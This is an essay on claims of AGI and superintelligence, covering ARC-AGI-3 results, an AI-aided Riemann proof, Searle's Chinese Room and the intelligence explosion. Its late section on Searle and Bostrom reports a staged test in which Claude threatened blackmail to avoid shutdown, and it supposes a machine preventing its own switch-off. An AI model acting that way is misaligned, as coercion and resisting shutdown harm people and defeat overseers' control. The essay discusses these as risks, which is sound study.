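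No score for Astra has appeared. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. The same paper notes that the ten abilities exclude six physical or sensory ones in the original theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs.

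In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill through enough training data or hand-written knowledge. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Suppose two people learn a card game, and one plays well after three hands while the other needs three thousand. The first is better at learning, even if the second ends up the better player. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

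### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

The first two versions of ARC-AGI used fixed puzzles to measure what ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls "passive fluid intelligence". The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

In one game, for example, the controls rotate a mechanism and lengthen or shorten its coloured bars. Players aren't told this, but Astra worked it out and recorded its plans in its own shorthand, in which "extend8 to3" meant extending the bar of colour 8 to length 3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that other models had made similar notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

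ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In its more successful setup, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, which would be about 29 actions where a typical person needed 60. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, so the result was a surprise.

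The result is strong evidence of efficient learning inside a game, but weaker evidence of efficient learning overall, because the count leaves out training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet first. People also come to a game with years of experience of objects, mazes and video games, so some prior learning is fair, but Astra had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

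Astra was also expensive to run, costing $18,817 for its best run. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $18 per completed game, including the bonus, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, far more than the test contains.

### Why one model had two scores

ARC Prize published two main scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each came from a different harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and turns during a test.

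A language model plays a game through a series of separate requests. In each one, the harness describes the current position, the model reasons in text and picks an action, and the harness carries it out. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model saved, so the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning with OpenAI's own features and condenses the history when the conversation gets too long (compaction).

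ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and reasoning set to none than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter also cut its use of tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text, by 49% and made it about 3.66 times faster.

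OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning preserved and compaction switched on.

The Next Web is right to criticise a widely shared September comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. But the article's headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no solutions or game rules and only lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning. If the adapter accounted for most of Astra's score, Sol should have come close to 99.9% with it too, but tripling Sol's 7.8% would give only about 23%. Astra needed the adapter to get nearly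 everything right, but a weaker model with the same kind of memory would still have failed most of the test.

### Is the model general, or the whole system?

ARC Prize has good reason to prefer the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, since every model plays under the same conditions. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way, which is harder to justify. This is like asking a person to play while forgetting everything after each move except what they had written on a card. The human players kept their memories throughout, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people.

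Generality depends more on whether the added software was built for the task. Project Debater's rebuttal module was useless outside debates, whereas preserving a model's reasoning helps with puzzle games, writing software and planning a conference. If the same added software works unchanged across many kinds of task, it makes sense to credit the generality to the whole system, just as we include people's memory when judging how clever they are.

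Tools make this less clear. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, an experimental harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But Astra wrote the programs itself, for a game it had never seen, whereas people wrote the programs for Project Debater.

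The adapter's memory is also limited to preserving reasoning during a game, which is different from remembering a colleague's preferences three months later. So the 99.9% result doesn't show that Astra would do well on the long-term memory tests where GPT-5 scored zero.

### Why ARC Prize and Marcus disagreed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it has almost nothing left to gain on the test. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had met the test's standard and described a "step-function change" in what leading models could do, but it declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The test's games are small and closed, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect.

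ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the games a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, so failure was more informative than success. A system that can't work out a small puzzle game will probably struggle in an unfamiliar office, but one that can may still be unable to settle a dispute between two departments, where the goal is unclear and people react differently each time.

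The AGI Society said that there is no generally accepted test for general AI, then compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests. The list includes Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation; the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and the employment test, in which a machine has to do ordinary people's jobs. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

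The society collected OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which range from 97.6% on very difficult mathematics problems to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a test may be so hard that few people would reach 41%. But they don't support the idea that Astra can do nearly everything people can.

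Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to Huang with a test that Marcus had devised earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten varied tasks, and success in eight would count as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game quickly, and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the video game task. The test is a useful check on breadth, but parts of it are too strict for a definition based on human ability, since hardly anybody can write a book of that quality. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, sets the standard at a well-educated adult.

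Ben Goertzel based his objection on his own use of Astra. He told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first criticism is an odd one to make of a candidate for human-level AI, because if Astra could do everything Goertzel can, it would meet most of the definitions above.

OpenAI launched a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that users complained of its faults. The score would be a gain of a tenth of a point if it was achieved with the Provider Adapter, but a large advance if it was achieved with the Standard harness, where it would also meet the condition that ARC Prize set for a future AGI.

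The new model's results on office work show why users could be dissatisfied despite a perfect score. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI tested it on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, with five attempts at each. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly every time. If all the questions were equally hard, with a probability *p* of success on each attempt, then

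*p*⁵ = 0.625, so *p* ≈ 0.91

If instead it always got the same 62.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong, its accuracy on a single attempt would be only 62.5%. Even the higher figure means about one wrong answer in eleven, an error rate that an accountant's employer would soon notice.

### Superintelligence and the singularity

Sam Altman made a larger claim in July, when he told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era* (Mullick, 2026) explains that he meant a feedback loop in which people use AI to write software and do research that improves the next AI. This is closest to Good's intelligence explosion, but much gentler. Sceptics replied that people still set the goals, build the infrastructure and judge the results. A loop that depends on people at every step can speed up progress without escaping their control,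 so Altman's evidence supports a weaker claim than the word "singularity" suggests.

On 22 November Elon Musk went further, writing on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming readers to the singularity. According to El Cronista (2026), he didn't name the system he meant or give specific evidence, but he was replying to a comment about a new mathematical proof. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more cautious, writing that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warning that AI might soon improve itself beyond human control, according to Common Dreams. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that there was any risk of this.

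Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Musk by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots can't match what an eight-year-old can do without training.

LeCun's examples are effective against Musk, because superintelligence has to cover virtually all domains of interest, and driving and housework are surely among them. They are less decisive against AGI, since Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills. The comparison with teenagers is also slightly unfair, because a beginner with 20 hours of practice can't drive safely in all conditions either, and has spent 17 years learning how objects move. Robots are improving too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts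 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. But that is still one failure in 25, in a factory where the parts are familiar and someone has arranged the workspace, and a kitchen full of children would be much harder.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that impressed Musk concerned the most famous open problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum

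ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that all the remaining zeros have a real part of ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude, along with a broader version on which many other results depend. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge said he replaced it with a series of transformations,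 and that Claude determined how long the series had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

Alpöge published the proof only as code in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses. The code runs to about 17 million lines, and a machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose exceeded 250,000 pages. Lean checks every step, but not whether the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Reviewers had to check that themselves, and also confirm that the code contained no extra assumptions.

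They did this quickly. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used several independently written proof checkers. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one reviewer compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own definition of the hypothesis, and found that the proof relied only on the three basic assumptions that Lean normally allows. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

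So the proof is very probably correct, though mathematicians don't yet understand it well. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, it requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The result is superhuman in the ordinary sense that generations of leading mathematicians had failed to achieve it. But Claude didn't achieve it alone, because Alpöge directed the search over about six weeks. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a model can use Lean to test thousands of arguments and discard the bad ones, but it has no such check when it advises someone whether to leave their husband.

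The proof shows how good Claude can be at mathematics with expert guidance, but it provides almost no evidence about how broad its abilities are. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would have general intelligence, but only because all people do. Claude, unlike Deep Blue, can also draft a contract or explain a poem, though we already knew that from its everyday use.

Musk's claim also depends on adding together the achievements of different systems, which the AGI Society warns against in the case of Astra. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Similarly, one company's model may prove theorems while another's sorts car parts, but calling them both "AI" doesn't mean that either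 can do both jobs.

### Do "narrow" and "general" still work?

The word "narrow" still describes Deep Blue, AlphaFold and Project Debater well, but systems that are clearly not narrow are harder to classify. Astra can take on a game nobody has explained to it, write software and solve research-level mathematics. However, OpenAI's own figures show that it fails many professional assignments, and its long-term memory has not been measured.

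People have uneven abilities too. Someone who can't form new memories after a brain injury may still talk well, play the piano and do arithmetic, and nobody would call their intelligence narrow. So a serious weakness in one ability doesn't make a system narrow. But it can prevent the system from doing many things that most adults do, such as learning a job over several months, and a system should be able to do those things before it is called AGI.

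A model like Astra is more accurately called "general-purpose" than "general". It has many uses, but nobody has shown that its range equals that of a human mind. Brockman and Huang may turn out to be right under some reasonable definition, and the gap with human abilities is much smaller than when GPT-5 appeared in 2025. But a buyer deciding whether Astra can replace an accountant will learn more from its error rate on spreadsheets than from whether its makers call it AGI.

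Astra is nevertheless far stronger evidence than Project Debater was that general AI is near. IBM's engineers could prepare a component for each step of a debate, but OpenAI's engineers could hardly have prepared one for each unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, so a model is more likely to succeed there if its methods carry over to new tasks. Even if the claims about Astra are premature, they could speed up the development of more general systems. Musser writes that the idea of AGI has already steered trillions of dollars in investment. Investors who believe that AGI has arrived have a strong reason to fund the next model.

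## Searle's Chinese Room

A language model can out-argue a champion debater without anyone knowing whether it understands the motion. John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument that a computer never understands anything just by running a program, however well it performs. Searle aimed it at what he called "strong AI", the claim that the right program has a mind, and not at the possibility of machines with a wide range of abilities.

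### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese.

1. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing.
2. They pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape.
3. They pass him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to send back.
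4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script" (background knowledge about restaurants, for instance), the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call his replies "answers" and the English rules "the program".
5. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers these questions equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, even though he has done everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program would do. Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

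The reasoning can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that they handle symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have content, meaning that thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. Therefore running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

The argument is valid, and few people deny that thoughts are about things. The main dispute is over whether form is enough for content, and Searle offers the room as evidence that it isn't.

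Searle denied only that a program could be enough for thinking, which is a narrower conclusion than many readers assume. He thought it obvious that machines could think, because brains are machines. He also allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine, perhaps from quite different chemicals, if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

### A debating machine in the room

The story works just as well with a debate. Suppose the symbols are a motion about preschool subsidies, a huge store of newspaper articles and an opponent's speech, all in Chinese. Following the rules, the man looks for certain strings of shapes, scores them, crosses out the repeats and copies the rest into a template. He produces a decent speech without knowing that it's about children.

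This conclusion is easy to accept for Project Debater, which once offered homicide as an alternative to suicide. That is the kind of mistake a man matching shapes would make. But Searle's argument doesn't depend on mistakes, since the answers in his room are perfect.

A language model would need a very different rule book. Llama 3.1 405B, which drew with experienced debaters, has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, and the man would have to use nearly all of them to produce each word fragment. At one multiplication per second, the first fragment of his speech would take almost 13,000 years. He still wouldn't learn any Chinese, but the figure is a reason to be careful with the thought experiment. It seems obvious that a man leafing through a book creates no understanding besides his own, but this is much less obvious for a process of this size.

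### The systems reply

Searle tried the argument out on AI researchers and answered their objections in the same paper. According to one objection, the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle also thought the reply would attribute minds to too many things, because at some level of description a stomach processes information too.

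In the memorising step, Searle assumes that if a man can't do something, no part of him can. This isn't always true, since a man's immune system can tell two viruses apart when he can't. A defender can say that the memorised program is a second mind, sharing a head with the first. Searle considered this version and replied that the English-speaking part knows what hamburgers are, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese part knows more than that, so Searle is begging the question, as he accused his opponents of doing.

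So the systems reply shows that the thought experiment isn't a proof, but it gives no reason to think the system understands. It remains the natural reply for functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache take this view of consciousness in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses to a study of Anthropic's Claude. They argue that being conscious of something just means that the information has become available throughout the brain, and that a machine could imitate this.

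### The robot reply

The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this gives up strong AI as he defined it, because the program alone is no longer enough. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but the man doesn't know this and has only gained more symbols to sort.

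This shows that the man doesn't know what the symbols refer to. However, the camera and legs connect the world to the robot, not to the man, so the question is again whether a whole system can understand something that one part of it doesn't. The robot reply therefore depends on the systems reply.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's case against programs that only manipulate symbols, but argued that symbols could get their meaning from a system's ability to recognise the things they stand for. On this view, Project Debater is a poor candidate for understanding because it worked only with words, and a model that also learns from images or controls a robot is a somewhat better one.

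Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possible moral status of AI and also contributed to the commentary, mention theories in which consciousness depends on sensing and regulating a living body. Under these theories, a robot that can see a hamburger through a camera but never gets hungry would not be conscious.

### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose a program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story. If the program doesn't understand the story, it's hard to explain how she does.

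Searle replaces the program with a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to one in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle thinks it is absurd to say that the pipes understand Chinese, or that the man and the pipes together do. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause thoughts.

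Searle doesn't explain what the brain's causal power is or how to detect it. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, which fits his view, but a simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums. The disagreement is about whether thinking is more like a storm or arithmetic.

Searle later rejected even the comparison with arithmetic. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises his argument that when a machine adds 2 and 2, its output means nothing until a person interprets it. According to a review of one of his books in The New York Review of Books, he concluded that if a machine runs a program only because some mind interprets it that way, a program can't explain how minds arise. He may be right about what the symbols mean, but a machine's calculations can have physical effects without anyone interpreting them, as when an autopilot's error flies a plane into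 a hillside.

This exchange continues, though mostly as an argument about consciousness. Butlin and his co-authors describe two biological views, one that today's computer hardware can't reproduce the fine details of what nerve cells do, and another that living cells matter for reasons beyond their function. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that such intuitions are often a disguised form of vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special ingredient. No experiment has settled the matter, and it isn't clear what kind of experiment could.

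### Passing for human

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. If the interrogator can't tell which is which, Turing argued, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Searle designed his imaginary room to pass this test. If he is right, a machine could pass it without understanding anything.

Machines can now pass at least a short version of the Turing test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The AI systems replied after a delay that imitated reading, thinking and typing.

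The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They told each model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and doesn't pretend to know much.

The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human, over 1,023 games.

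| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so with the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Jones and Bergen say that Llama passed too, because its result with the persona wasn't significantly below 50% in either group. That is a weaker kind of pass, because a difference could exist even though the test didn't find one.

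Two of the results support Searle's doubts about the test, even if one rejects his Chinese room argument. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the researchers gave the same network a persona. The instructions may have changed how the model used its knowledge, but they can hardly have doubled its understanding. ELIZA, which Searle named in 1980 as a program his argument covered, did as well as GPT-4o. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

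The interrogators rarely tested for understanding either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was often a good clue that somebody was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and only indirectly how intelligent it is.

A common objection to Searle is that we also have only behaviour as evidence that other people have minds. He replied that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they do. He admitted that he couldn't resist crediting a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind until he learned that a program explained its behaviour. Learning this would be a fair reason to stop relying on the behaviour as evidence, but it wouldn't show that the robot has no mind unless the Chinese Room had already shown that programs can't produce one.

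### A "workspace" inside Claude

Researchers can now study what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. According to their theory, the brain does most of its work unconsciously in specialised systems. We become conscious of information when it enters a small shared channel that makes it available to all of those systems.

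The researchers, who work at Anthropic, mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. To find out which words the numbers in a particular layer make more likely, the researchers calculated

*J* = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in the layer being studied)

The researchers averaged across 1,000 sample texts and all later positions in each text. This picks out patterns that tend to make the model produce a certain word at some point, not just in one sentence. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space.

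They then tested what the patterns do by swapping them. When Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to those for China.

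The J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in Claude's typical representation of a concept. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space part of the representation for that of another sport, the new sport became one of Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation instead had this effect in only 5%.

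Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. With the J-space removed altogether, Claude could still chat and answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

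This is good evidence that Claude does more than repeat familiar strings of words. It represents the spider as an intermediate step and uses that step to reach an answer. Anthropic was studying its own product, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on another model.

The study doesn't prove that Claude understands what a spider is. Everything in the J-space is arithmetic, which the man in the room could do by hand without learning that the topic was spiders. The researchers also identified the "spider" pattern by its effect on the word "spider", which connects the pattern to a word but not to any animal. The study can't settle the argument between Searle and functionalists, because Searle could accept every result without changing his mind. A functionalist, however, should become more confident that Claude understands, because functionalists think understanding consists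 of this kind of organisation.

It also does not settle whether Claude is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that some information in the model is available for reasoning and report, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Butlin and his co-authors call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found inside a language model, but remain highly uncertain. They also doubt that the study has shown a single workspace, since the patterns might be useful for separate reasons and have little to do with one another. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories from a conversation.

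### Searle against Bostrom

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with our survival. Searle reviewed the book that October in *The New York Review of Books*, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's central claim that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

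Searle turned the Chinese Room into an argument about safety. If programs don't produce real beliefs or desires, a computer can't want to harm anyone. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he told readers not to fear "super intelligent computers intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". But he accepted that people could program robots to kill. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises Searle's view that computers are dangerous only in the way that fire and nuclear reactors are, because people can misuse them.

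Searle also slightly misdescribed Bostrom's book. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objects that Searle made Bostrom sound sure that intelligent machines would arrive "soon".

The philosopher David Chalmers, who has defended a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, had already replied in 2010 that machines could transform the world without being conscious (quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom*, an online discussion; Forumite, 2022). Bostrom's argument doesn't require conscious machines, because he defines superintelligence by performance. It does require machines with goals, but a goal in his sense can be just a tendency to choose actions that lead to a particular result. A chess program has goals of this kind, even though it feels no hostility toward its opponent.

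Searle anticipated part of this. He agreed that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane, but insisted that a malicious motive has to be real. He was right about malice. If he is also right that running a program isn't enough to produce a mind, we needn't worry that a clever computer will come to hate us. But Bostrom's machine doesn't have to hate anyone to be dangerous. A machine with the task of keeping a factory running might work out that the factory will stop if somebody switches the machine off. Preventing that would help with the task, whether or not the machine cares about the factory or itself.

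Whether a machine understands its own words might matter little to a victim. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was working as an email assistant in a staged scenario when it found out that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Normally it never threatened blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". If Searle is right, Claude didn't want anything or understand its threat, but a real executive would have received the same email.

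Chalmers and Bostrom therefore have the stronger argument, but it shows only that a machine without a mind could be dangerous. How likely that is depends on what goals such machines end up with, how persistently they pursue them and how well people can control them, and the Chinese Room has no bearing on any of these.

An intelligence explosion doesn't need strong AI either, only machines that are good at designing better machines. Suppose the people outside the room ask in Chinese for a better way to train AI, and the answers are as good as the best engineer's. A system built from those answers will work as well as one built from the engineer's, even though the man who wrote them out has no idea what they're for. Searle can't object that research takes real understanding and that machines without it will get stuck, because he stipulated that the room performs as well as someone who understands.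 The objection is a prediction about performance, which experiments can test.

### If strong AI is false

If Searle is right, AI could be as dangerous as Bostrom fears, but people would need to think about the danger differently. A model's apology wouldn't be a sign of remorse, so people should trust it only as far as the model's behavior after earlier apologies justified. The people who built or used the system would be entirely responsible for any harm. The worst outcome, in which machines replace us, would also be worse, because the machines would be mindless and nobody would be left to enjoy whatever they produced.

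If Searle is right, running a program never by itself creates someone who can suffer. On the common view that only beings with experiences can be wronged, deleting a language model would then harm it no more than deleting a spreadsheet, unless its hardware gave it a mind. Searle allowed for that possibility, so a future machine with the brain's causal powers could matter morally even if today's chatbots don't.

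Butlin and his co-authors mention the view that a being could have moral standing without experience, either because it has information available for reasoning and decisions or because it has agency, the capacity to act on goals. Someone who holds that view might give Claude some moral standing even if it feels nothing.

Even if strong AI is true, that wouldn't settle whether it is wrong to delete a program that understands, either. The program might fully understand that a situation is bad without feeling bad, just as a person can think about pain without being in any. We would also want to know whether anything could feel good or bad to it.

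## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. His argument for an explosion takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
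2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition when they quote him.

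Step 3 follows from the first two. According to Good, step 4 follows "unquestionably", but it needs a further assumption, because each new machine might improve on the last by less and less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and points out that a shortage of other resources, such as computers, could also hold up the process.

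At a talk in Berkeley, a teacher gave David Chalmers a parody of Good's argument that exposes the gap in it. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better, and because pupils' brains have a limited capacity. AI design may differ because engineers can enlarge a neural network. But the two arguments have the same form, so any difference has to come from facts about AI research.

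### Chalmers's three steps

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives a more careful version of Good's argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse.

| Premise | Claim | Main support | Time allowed |
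|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI | People will be able to simulate a brain; evolution has already produced intelligence | Centuries |
| Extension | AI will lead to AI+ | People can improve the method that produced AI | Decades |
| Amplification | AI+ will lead to AI++ | Each machine can design a better one | Decades |

For the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that the evolution of intelligence may have been extraordinarily lucky. Intelligent observers exist only where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens, so our own existence is little evidence of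 how hard it was. Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

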